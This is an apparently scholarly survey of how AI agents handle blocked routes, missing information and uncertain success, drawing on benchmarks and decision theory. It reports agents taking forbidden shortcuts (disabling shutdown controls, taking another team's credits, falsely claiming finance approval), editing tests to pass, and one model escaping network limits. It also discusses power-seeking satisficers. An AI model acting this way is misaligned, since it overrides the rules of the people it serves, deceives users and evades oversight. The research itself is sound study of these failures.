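*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether infeasibility makes agents more likely to use forbidden means. The paper introduces seven office tasks that give an agent a command line, policy documents, logs and tools. Each task has an official route and a shortcut.

| Assigned job | Shortcut |
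|---|---|
| Get a ledger audit to pass | Draw on a restricted reserve |
| Cover a shortfall in cloud credits | Take another team's credits without finance approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use a higher-priority account assigned to someone else |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a model's training run before a cost-control shutdown | Disable the shutdown controls |
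| Submit analyses before a virtual machine closes down | Interfere with the closure or forge the submission |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Keep hidden notes for later sessions |

In the baseline condition, the shortcut is useful but forbidden and the official route is open. The other seven conditions vary these circumstances. Ten models attempted every task three times in every condition, making 1,680 runs, or 210 per condition. The researchers counted 86 runs (5.1%) in which a model took a shortcut. They directly report the counts for the baseline (4) and the blocked route (37). The other counts follow from their percentages and the total.

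| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 |
| Agent under observation | 6 |
| Vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| Critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential wording | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Official route blocked | 37 |

Of the 86 runs behind the 5.1% figure, 18 broke no rule because they come from the two conditions that permitted the shortcut. Without those conditions, the rate of rule-breaking is 68 of 1,260, or 5.4%.

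Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points. But agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 blocked runs, and most of those runs ended with the task unfinished. Making the shortcut useless while still permitting it cut the rate by 7.6 points, as the shadow-price argument predicts.

Raising the stakes changed nothing, but the official route was open in both high-stakes conditions. Agents completed 98.9% of the tasks whenever that route was open, so they had little reason to break a rule, however much depended on success. No condition combined critical stakes with a blocked route, where pressure would be most likely to matter.

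Gemini 3 Flash took a shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. None of the other six models exceeded 6.5%. The two Gemini models averaged 14.8 points above the rest, but the size of that gap is uncertain because there were only seven tasks. Resampling the tasks gives a 95% interval from 5.2 to 26.6 points. Three of the tasks (the cloud credits, the rollout and the closing virtual machine) accounted for 73 of the 86 shortcuts.

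Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then audited the 86 runs with the help of three AI models, one of which was also among the ten being tested. The audit confirmed that in 83 runs the agent had taken a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the relevant policy or limits before it acted. So most of these agents started with the official route and went beyond it only when they got stuck.

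In two runs of the cloud-credit task, agents responded differently to the same shortfall. The platform team has no credits left and needs 900 more. Its services will slow down in six hours, and an official extension would take 72. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both scaled the services down to the documented safe minimum, which reduced the shortfall to 500. GPT-5.5 then recorded that the incident needed further action, explained that moving credits between teams required finance approval, and left the task incomplete. GLM-5.1 instead moved 500 credits from another team, recorded the problem as mitigated, and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later.

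GPT-5.5's report works as an excuse in the planning sense because it identifies the approval that would make the task solvable. GLM-5.1 identified the same missing approval and supplied it without permission. The benchmark scores completion separately from shortcuts, and GLM-5.1 did better on completion alone. GLM-5.1 was open about the transfer, but in another run of the task, under the vague policy, Gemini 3 Flash made a similar transfer and told the user that finance had approved it.

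A small follow-up tested remedies on the two Gemini models, using the three tasks with the most shortcuts. With the official route blocked again, the models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three remedies cut this to 4 of 18: an approved way to report a blocker, which counted as completing the task; a general reminder to report blockers; and a statement of the specific rule in the prompt. The other 14 runs all ended with an accepted report under the first remedy, while most ended incomplete under the other two.

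The remedies worked better on Gemini 3.1 Pro than on Gemini 3 Flash. With the approved report, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from seven shortcuts in nine runs to one, and Gemini 3 Flash went from six to three. In its one remaining case, Gemini 3.1 Pro overrode the maintenance controls, finished the rollout and then filed a blocker report. The 18 runs per condition indicate that the remedies reduce shortcuts, but are too few to estimate reliably by how much.

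The main benchmark has limits. The tasks are short simulations without real users or lasting consequences, and some agents may have suspected a test without mentioning it. The automatic scoring was also imperfect. In two blocked runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have triggered a detector just by reading files. Most importantly, every blocked task came with a shortcut that worked, and an agent that has to find or build one may behave differently. The scores also record what agents did, not why, although agents took the shortcut less often when it became useless, which suggests that usefulness was part of the reason.

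### Tests that no correct program can pass

Researchers like impossible tasks because any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut (*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, 2026). In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) applied this idea to programming. They took existing tasks that pair a written specification with automatic tests, and altered the tests so that no program meeting the specification could pass. They instructed the agents to prioritize the specification, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, so any pass counted as cheating.

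The benchmark has two versions of each task. The one-off version changes a single expected answer so that a test contradicts the specification, for example by requiring 5 where the specification implies 4. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so the same calculation has to give both 4 and 5. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems.

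On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. A plausible reason is that an agent might take a single odd test as a sign of what the user really wants, but it can't read two contradictory tests that way. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier, though one might expect agents to cheat when the honest work is hard.

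The wording of the instruction had a large effect on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose instruction to 1% with the strictest one, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. The older OpenAI model o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict instruction. The strict wording helped much less on SWE-bench, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

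One problem was that agents had been told to stop but had no real way to do so, because the set-up made them use a fixed number of turns and kept showing them which tests had failed. When the researchers added an option to flag the task for a human and end the run immediately, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. As in the Gemini follow-up, a permitted way to stop helped a lot, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

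The original percentages are less exact than they look, because some tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to the intended contradiction. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks (16%) and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones (19%) because the benchmark's own changes had broken the test files. Some files, for example, would no longer compile.

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on seven of the conflicting tasks. In 46 runs without misleading information, no agent edited the protected tests, but the agents differed in how they ended the runs. Under a strict prompt that didn't say how to end the run, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated to a human in all 13 runs. Under the original benchmark's wording, which told it to stop, it escalated in none of seven runs. An employer who wants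 to hear about a problem should therefore ask for a report as well as telling the agent to stop.

Zhang also gave agents a forged message saying that a human had authorised them to edit the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol edited the tests in two of seven runs when it had a full set of editing tools. This case resembles the constraint marked as never to be removed, except that here someone else appeared to have removed the mark.

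The results can't be fairly compared with GPT-5's 54%, though they look far better. Zhang told the agents from the start that the tests contradicted each other, so they didn't have to discover it. Zhang also measured only edits to the tests, which are one way of cheating among others. Some groups contained only two runs.

### A post with an impossible timestamp

Researchers made the tasks in these benchmarks impossible on purpose. OpenAI describes an accidental case in its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, which a later section covers. During training, an agent was told to publish a post on a local social media site with an updated time of noon on 22 April 2025, but the interface it was given had no way to set the time.

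The post had to show that time and the agent had to work through the interface, but the interface couldn't change the time. The agent searched its environment broadly, gained access it wasn't meant to have and changed the time. The training process rewarded it for this. The agent could have published the post and reported that the setting was missing instead.

In the blocked runs of the workplace benchmark, the agents that took shortcuts broke written rules. Here the limit was mostly implicit in the tools, and the agent met the only explicit requirement. The reward made similar behaviour more likely in future, whether or not the agent had understood that it was going out of bounds. OpenAI tries to fix faulty training tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration errors and the scale of training make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended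 way. Agents will therefore probably keep encountering some infeasible tasks in training and being rewarded for getting around them.

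## When the solver does not know enough

A solver with all the tools and time it needs can still choose badly because it lacks a fact. The robot that missed an object on the table only had to look again, but the writer investigating the fall in sales had no clear point at which to stop interviewing. The value of information is how much better the solver can expect its decision to turn out if it gets that information first. Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is a classic source on how to work this out.

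### Two roads and a deadline

Suppose a driver has 40 minutes to reach an airport and can take either of two roads. Road A takes 35 minutes with probability 0.7 and 60 minutes otherwise. Road B takes 38 minutes with probability 0.8 and 55 minutes otherwise. The travel times on the two roads are independent. With no further information, the driver should take road B, which gives a 0.8 chance of arriving on time.

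Now suppose the driver can check the traffic on road A before leaving. If A is clear, the driver takes it and is sure to be on time. If A is slow, the driver takes B and still has a 0.8 chance. The overall chance is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, which is 0.14 higher than taking B without checking. Checking B instead gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, which is also 0.94.

Once the driver has checked one road, checking the other doesn't help. If A is clear, the driver takes A. If A is slow, the driver takes B whatever the traffic there, because taking A would certainly make the driver late. In general, information doesn't help with a choice when no possible finding would change it.

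With a 60-minute deadline, the driver always arrives in time on either road, so information about the roads has no value. It also has no value with a 36-minute deadline, because only road A can be fast enough and the driver should take it even though it may be too slow. Traffic reports are worth having only when the deadline is at least 38 minutes and less than 55.

An unstated preference can make idle information useful, as it did with extra press time at the pottery. If the driver with 60 minutes would also like to arrive as early as possible, the best choice without checking either road is B, which takes 41.4 minutes on average. Checking A first cuts the average to 36.9 minutes. Also checking B is still idle, because even a slow B is faster than a slow A.

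The example also shows the most that any search could achieve. With 40 minutes and a traffic check, the driver is late only when both roads are slow, which happens 6% of the time. Finding a third road or a train can therefore raise the chance of arriving on time by at most 6 percentage points.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If arriving on time counts as 1 and arriving late as 0, the driver's expected utility is the chance of being on time. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives a short version of the proof. The two roads can illustrate it. Each entry below is the chance that road A is in the given state and the driver arrives within 40 minutes.

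| | A is clear | A is slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take road A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Take road B | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Best choice in each column | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.94 |

A driver who doesn't check has to pick one row and accept its total. A driver who checks can pick the better entry in each column. Picking column by column can never give a lower total than picking a single row. In symbols, if g(k, j) is what action j contributes to expected utility in the cases where the finding is k, then

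Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

The two sides are equal when one action is at least as good as every other whatever the finding, which is the same condition as the test for idle information. Good's theorem had forerunners. Skyrms describes unpublished pages from the 1920s in which the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another forerunner in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

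One of the theorem's assumptions is that gathering information uses up nothing the solver needs, but a driver with a deadline often loses time by gathering it. If checking road A takes three minutes, road B can no longer get the driver there in time. The chance of success then falls from 0.8 to 0.7, so it would be better to leave without checking.

Getting the information must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it still works, which uses it up. The solver also has to know that it will revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action.

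Skyrms adds that the result holds in standard decision theory but fails in evidential decision theory, where an action's value depends partly on what choosing it would indicate about the world. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the assumptions behind it.

For an ordinary task, the assumption to check is usually how much effort it takes to get information. As with other resources, an agent whose goal leaves out this effort has a reason to pursue any information that might change its choice. It can tell that information won't change its choice only if it knows what it might find. The driver can do this because they know every road and every possible journey time, but the writer can't because they don't know what a former customer might say.

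### Knowing that a list is complete

A program can stop searching if it has a record that it has found everything of the relevant kind. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built this ability into a softbot, a software robot that carried out requests by typing Unix commands. One command, "ls -a", lists every file in a directory. After running it, the softbot recorded the files listed and the fact that the list for that directory was complete. Golden and colleagues call the second record local closed-world information.

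Once the softbot had listed a directory, it could answer "no" when asked whether the directory contained a file that wasn't in the listing. If it hadn't listed the directory, it answered "unknown". It therefore applied Reiter's closed-world assumption only where it had grounds to.

A softbot that knows the length of every file in a directory loses that complete knowledge if it compresses one of them or moves in a file of unknown length. The planner tracked these effects, but it assumed that nobody else was changing the files unnoticed. The softbot partly relaxed this assumption by giving its beliefs expiry dates.

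The softbot used the records to decide when to stop looking. It never made or planned an observation to answer a question that its complete information already covered. Golden and colleagues tested this rule on two sets of file-handling problems. In a set of 14 solvable problems, it cut the steps executed from 140 to 55. In a set of 22 problems, nine of which had no solution, it cut them from 724 to 55. The true savings were larger, because without the rule the softbot ran out of time on nine of the 36 problems.

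The rule probably saved the most work on unsolvable problems, where it let the softbot quickly establish that what it was searching for didn't exist. Without the rule, the softbot went on what Golden and colleagues call a "massive search", repeating observations in case one turned up something new.

In their everyday example, someone asks the softbot for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80, and the airline offers no such fare. If the softbot knows that the airline lists all its own flights, it can report that there isn't one. Otherwise it has a reason to try every travel agent in every directory, and may contact the same agent several times under different telephone numbers.

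Later work improved the reasoning. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni et al., 1997) gives a method for drawing and updating closed-world conclusions, and *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas) gives a more general one. Neither method tests whether a fact is worth knowing. The driver can stop after checking road A without knowing about road B, whereas the softbot's rule would allow a second check. A solver with both tests can stop when there is nothing left to find, or earlier if further information wouldn't matter.

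### Searches without a clear end

The web has no command like `ls -a`, which lists every file in a directory. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 research questions, many of which ask for a complete list. To answer one of those, an agent has to judge whether there are more items it hasn't found. Gupta and colleagues saw agents both stop too early and pad their lists with doubtful answers in case some were right.

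Naming a data source in a question can make it much easier to know when a list is complete. For example, one question asks for every country with between one and two million people that also meets set levels of life expectancy and measles immunisation, according to World Bank data for 2023. An agent that has gone through the World Bank's table has no other source to check. A request for all the mRNA vaccine trials that began in 2024 names no source, so the agent can't be sure it has found them all.

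More searching doesn't reliably help when the end is unclear. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six agents on 830 questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had already marked which documents held the evidence for each answer, so Liu and Zhu could see when an agent found it. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33.

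Successful runs usually found their evidence early and stopped soon afterwards. Failed runs found only part of the evidence or none, then kept searching much longer without finding the rest. If the agents had stopped after 20 searches, they would have kept 86% to 92% of their correct answers, assuming that stopping early didn't change the answers. Depending on the agent, 36% to 52% of errors occurred even though the agent had already retrieved a document sufficient to work out the answer, so missing information didn't cause those failures.

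Hard questions need more searching and produce more failures, so the long runs didn't necessarily fail because they were long. Still, an agent that has run 20 fruitless searches should probably reconsider its approach before searching again. The stronger agents in the study repeated themselves less.

An agent can also respond to poor results by looking where its task doesn't allow. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model working on a search task reached an outside chatbot despite network limits, and that the company then paused training of its most capable models.

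### Facts that only the user has

A solver that lacks information can search outside the task, read what came with the task more closely, or ask the user. Reading usually takes little effort and stays within the information supplied. Asking takes some of the user's attention, but it may be the only way to find out what the user wants or allows, which may not be written down anywhere.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much it helps agents to ask for missing information. They took tasks that agents could usually do and deleted one or two pieces of information from each, producing 285 incomplete versions. Agents could question a simulated user who knew what was missing. One hundred of the incomplete tasks involved using various software tools, and Claude Opus 4.5 had completed the original version of each at least once in three attempts. On the incomplete versions, its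 success rate was 47% when it could not ask questions and 78% when it could.

On 100 software-repair tasks, agents often did as well by reading the code as by asking questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% when it couldn't ask and did no better when it could, though it asked in only 11% of its runs. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. In earlier trials on 35 of these tasks, agents had reliably worked out the missing detail themselves, presumably from the code, so they had no need to ask about it.

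*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with several gaps in the information provided. An agent cannot fill these gaps by exploring or guessing, and it must fill all of them to succeed. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to decide for itself what to ask, it solved 39.3%, and its questions covered 61.2% of the gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate fell from 86.0% to 5.3%, and its questions covered 14.0% of the gaps. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4%.

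Agents still needed to read the databases to discover what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database instructions but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An instruction to count "quick pit stops" may look complete until the solver finds that nothing in the database defines "quick".

### How much to ask, and when

Asking the user more questions has diminishing returns. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was a busy executive, and in others that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer. In 300 runs it asked the executive 124 questions, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. It asked the waiting user 266 questions, and its score rose by 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added about half as much each as the first 124. Whether they were worth asking depends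 on the value of the user's time, which Pu and colleagues didn't try to measure.

An answer can also arrive too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 of the incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at fixed points during each run. On the tool-use tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal had a success rate of 0.40 over three attempts. If they learned it a tenth of the way through, the rate was 0.78, almost the same as with full instructions. If they learned it halfway through, by which point they had done much of their work toward the wrong result, the rate was 0.44.

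Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, but when it arrived 90% of the way through, agents did worse than if they had never received it (0.25 against 0.33). This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that a solver makes good use of what it learns, because an agent that starts rewriting nearly finished work with few steps left may not do so. The groups of tasks were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

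When Gulati and colleagues let agents decide when to ask questions on a set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is late if the missing information is the goal. But in the work by Pu and colleagues, on tasks from the same source, the same three models had asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs. How often a model asks evidently depends a lot on the set-up, so we can learn little about the model itself from a single figure.

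Telling models to ask doesn't seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They trained a model with a reward based on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, as estimated by a separate, fixed model. This comes close to rewarding useful information, but a reply can raise that probability without changing the decision.

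### Guessing, and gaps that don't show

An agent that neither asks nor searches has to guess. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied this in 69 kinds of maintenance work on software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, from fully explicit to vague, and let five combinations of model and harness act without confirmation. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work.)

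When the instruction named its target exactly and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest targets, such as "the old one", that share fell to 8.6%, and the agent touched a wrong object in 75.1%. Depending on the combination, between 27% and 46% of all runs went beyond the intended target or scope.

A question is worth more when a wrong guess would do more damage, but the agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). They asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because an agent that sees four old branches has an obvious question to ask. The harness also mattered, with Codex-5.1-mini asking in 31.8% of runs in one and 10.5% in another.

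Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, compared kinds of gap using newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote seven versions of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and each of the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. The context includes which data to use and how to submit the result. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

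| Version | Finished (%) | Finished within the rules (%) | Tokens per run (thousands) | Estimated gain from asking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 76.5 | 107 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 25.0 | 127 | 6.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 12.5 | 120 | 24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 27.8 | 181 | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 19.4 | 166 | 9.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 33.7 | 126 | 3.1 |
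| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 0.0 | 138 | 3.2 |

Gaps in the context raised token use the most, by about 60%. Huang and colleagues think this may be because agents had to find and compare possible sources. The gains in the last column are estimates, because nobody answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. In effect, they assumed that one request would bring all the missing information.

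Agents finished tasks with missing constraints as often as complete ones, but never without breaking a rule. This was partly due to the study's design, which offered restricted tools alongside the proper ones and held agents to rules they hadn't been told. But an agent in a real office can face the same problem. A solver can tell when an instruction leaves out the goal, but an instruction that leaves out a ban on opening certain files still looks complete, so a solver that assumes unlisted rules don't exist has no reason to ask. Huang and colleagues advise users to state the permitted operations and data access first, because agents rarely ask about them.

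## When success can never be certain

A clear road A guaranteed that the driver would arrive on time, but few observations outside a textbook make an outcome certain. A solver that seems to have finished may still have some doubt, and even a small doubt can be a reason to keep working.

### The cauldron and the recount

In Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the broomstick a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. This goal looks closed because it concerns only one cauldron, ignores everything after one o'clock, and ranks no outcome above a full cauldron.

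The broomstick maximises expected utility, which for this goal is the probability that the cauldron will be full. When the cauldron looks full, that probability is high but below 1, because the camera might be faulty or the memory of pouring might be false. Another bucket raises it slightly. Since nothing in the goal counts against pouring, another bucket is always better than stopping, and the workshop floods. The goal requires only a limited amount of water, but it creates an open-ended subgoal of making sure the cauldron is full.

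Bostrom makes the same argument in *Superintelligence* about a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. The machine might have miscounted, or might misremember making them, so it always gains a little by counting again and by building more equipment to count with. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, makes the same point with ten paperclips.

The word "exactly" changes how the machine handles uncertainty. The broomstick can pour without checking, because extra water doesn't interfere with its goal. A machine that added a paperclip to be safe might make a correct total wrong, so it has to count first. Recounting is useful because it might reveal a missing paperclip, which the machine could then replace.

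### What each extra attempt adds

The strength of this pressure depends on how fast the doubt shrinks. Suppose each attempt at a task fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the solver can't see whether an attempt worked. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.1ⁿ. If success is worth 1,000, attempt n adds 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value.

| Attempts | Chance of success | Value added by the last attempt |
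|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 900 |
| 2 | 99% | 90 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 9 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.9 |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 0.009 |

If success is worth a thousand and each attempt subtracts 1 from the net gain, the solver should stop after three attempts, because a fourth would add less than 1 in expected value. Raising the value of success to a million only doubles the number of worthwhile attempts, to six. The best computing budget for a proof grew slowly with the proof's value for the same reason.

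If attempts have no downside, every one is worth making, but the gains soon become tiny. A program that stored its chance of success as an ordinary 64-bit number would round it to exactly 1 by the seventeenth attempt and then calculate no gain from an eighteenth. The thought experiment requires a solver that acts on any gain, however small.

Being able to check the result helps a great deal. Suppose each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and a glance reveals a failed attempt 99% of the time and never mistakes a success for a failure. After one attempt that looks fine, the chance of failure is about 0.11%, and a second attempt would raise the chance of success by just under 1 in 1,000. One attempt that passes a glance is therefore almost as good as three blind attempts.

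Extra attempts can also do harm. If every bucket had a one-in-a-million chance of cracking the cauldron, even a broomstick that had no penalty for using water should stop after six, because a seventh would raise the chance of success by only 0.9 in a million. AI agents face this problem in practice when a tool carries out an action but reports an error or times out. An agent that tries again without checking may place the same order twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that checks whether the action took effect and allows a retry only if it didn't. The wrapper made agents more reliable without changing the underlying model.

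Shops have long had to decide how much safety stock, or stock beyond average demand, to hold as protection against running out. Suppose monthly demand for a shop's lamps follows a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely demand varies) of 20.

| Chance of not running out | Standard deviations of safety stock | Extra lamps, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.645 | 33 |
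| 99% | 2.326 | 47 |
| 99.9% | 3.090 | 62 |
| 99.9999% | 4.753 | 95 |

Cutting the risk from one in 20 to one in a million takes less than three times as much safety stock. No amount of stock brings the risk to zero, because a normal curve has no upper limit, but the shopkeeper has a reason to stop adding more, because unsold lamps cost money. If each unsold lamp costs £1 and each missed sale costs £19, the best level of cover is 19 ÷ (19 + 1), or 95%. If a missed sale costs £99, the best level is 99%. Only a shopkeeper who lost nothing on unsold lamps would, like the broomstick, have no reason to stop.

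### Failures that repetition can't fix

These calculations assume that attempts fail independently. In practice, a single cause can make every attempt fail. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a visitor will knock the cauldron over just before one o'clock. However many buckets the broomstick pours, the chance of success can't exceed 99.9%. The chance of failure after n attempts is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1ⁿ, which is about 0.1% after six attempts. The calculation without the visitor gave one in a million, which is too low by a factor of about a thousand.

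Repeating the same action can't lower that floor. The broomstick has to do something different, such as lock the workshop door. After three buckets, a fourth is worth about 0.9, while keeping the visitor out is worth about 1. A solver that cares only about success therefore soon has more reason to control its surroundings than to keep pouring. This makes the flood a slightly misleading picture of the danger.

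The same applies to checking. If the camera has jammed on an old picture of a full cauldron, looking through it a thousand times is no better than looking once, but a dipstick would help. If the broomstick has filled the wrong cauldron, neither more water nor a dipstick will help, but Mickey could say which cauldron he meant. The shop has the same problem if it keeps all its safety stock in one warehouse and the warehouse burns down.

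### Giving the solver a reason to stop

The simplest remedy is to penalize effort, and in the example a penalty of 1 per attempt was enough. A penalty above 900 would prevent even the first attempt, so somebody has to choose the amount sensibly. The penalty also has to cover the right things. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent that doesn't care what happens in some region of its world. They define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action there that returns all the resources it needs and yields more. Solar panels, for example, eventually produce more energy than was used to make them. If the agent has enough idle resources to start a cheap lunch, adding it to the plan never makes the outcome worse by the agent's own standard. A penalty on net energy use would therefore not discourage a broomstick from covering the neighbours' fields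 with solar panels, so the penalty would have to include what the neighbours lose.

Another remedy is to ask for less than certainty. Under Arbital's rule, any plan that gives at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron is acceptable. Two blind buckets meet that standard, and more laborious plans don't meet it any better. The rule removes the reason to do too much but doesn't forbid it. Yudkowsky points out that flooding the workshop also meets the standard, as does a plan that fills the cauldron and destroys the world after one o'clock. He adds that some part of the machine might still have an unlimited aim, such as using memory as efficiently as possible.

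The level of the threshold also matters. While the visitor is around, no number of buckets can give a 99.95% chance of success, so the solver can't meet a threshold that high by pouring alone. It then needs to lock the door or find some other means, which means a rule intended to limit the solver's efforts gives it a reason to change its surroundings.

### Can a satisficer stay one?

An agent that follows a threshold rule is a satisficer. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) objects that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser produces at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, so becoming one is an easy way to reach the threshold, particularly for an agent that can rewrite its own code.

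A commenter called BruceyB gave an example. Sally accepts anything with an expected value of at least nine paperclips. On a game show, she tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she can refuse them and take ten instead. Sally knows that she will accept the nine, so her expected prize is (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. She can reach the threshold only by first rewriting herself as a maximiser, because she will then refuse the nine and take ten, which raises her expected prize to (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9.

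The example works because Sally decides one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the nine and would not need to change herself. A satisficer that can already meet its threshold has no particular reason to become a maximiser, so "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong. The danger he describes is still real, because the satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming one either. Another commenter worried about a satisficer that builds a resource-gathering helper, meets its target and leaves the helper running.

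Much of the dispute was about what "satisficer" means. Several commenters preferred an agent whose utility rises until it has nine paperclips and then stays flat. That agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, like the broomstick, so it can keep checking for ever. Armstrong's version can stop, but it can also accept strange gambles. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten paperclips, so it passes a threshold of nine even though it will almost certainly produce none. Yudkowsky's threshold avoids this because no outcome is worth more than 1.

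An agent required to keep its expected utility above a threshold permanently could blind itself once it was confident enough, since it would then receive no evidence that could lower its estimate, as noted in the discussion under Armstrong's post. The usual arguments about resources also apply to agents with a threshold. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends theorems about power-seeking to satisficers and quantilizers.

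### Choosing at random among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed quantilization to deal with the plans that a threshold lets through. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, which Taylor presented at a 2016 workshop. The designer starts with a distribution of actions, such as those people would take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the top 10%.

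Suppose people fill cauldrons in 1,000 equally likely ways, one of which floods the workshop. Flooding makes a full cauldron most certain, so that plan ranks first and a maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10%, or 100 plans, floods the workshop 1% of the time. One that picks from the top 1%, or ten plans, floods it 10% of the time. Taylor proved that, in general, the expected harm of drawing from the top 10% is at most ten times that of drawing from the whole distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most a hundred times. This is because narrowing the choice to a tenth can multiply the probability of any action by no more than ten.

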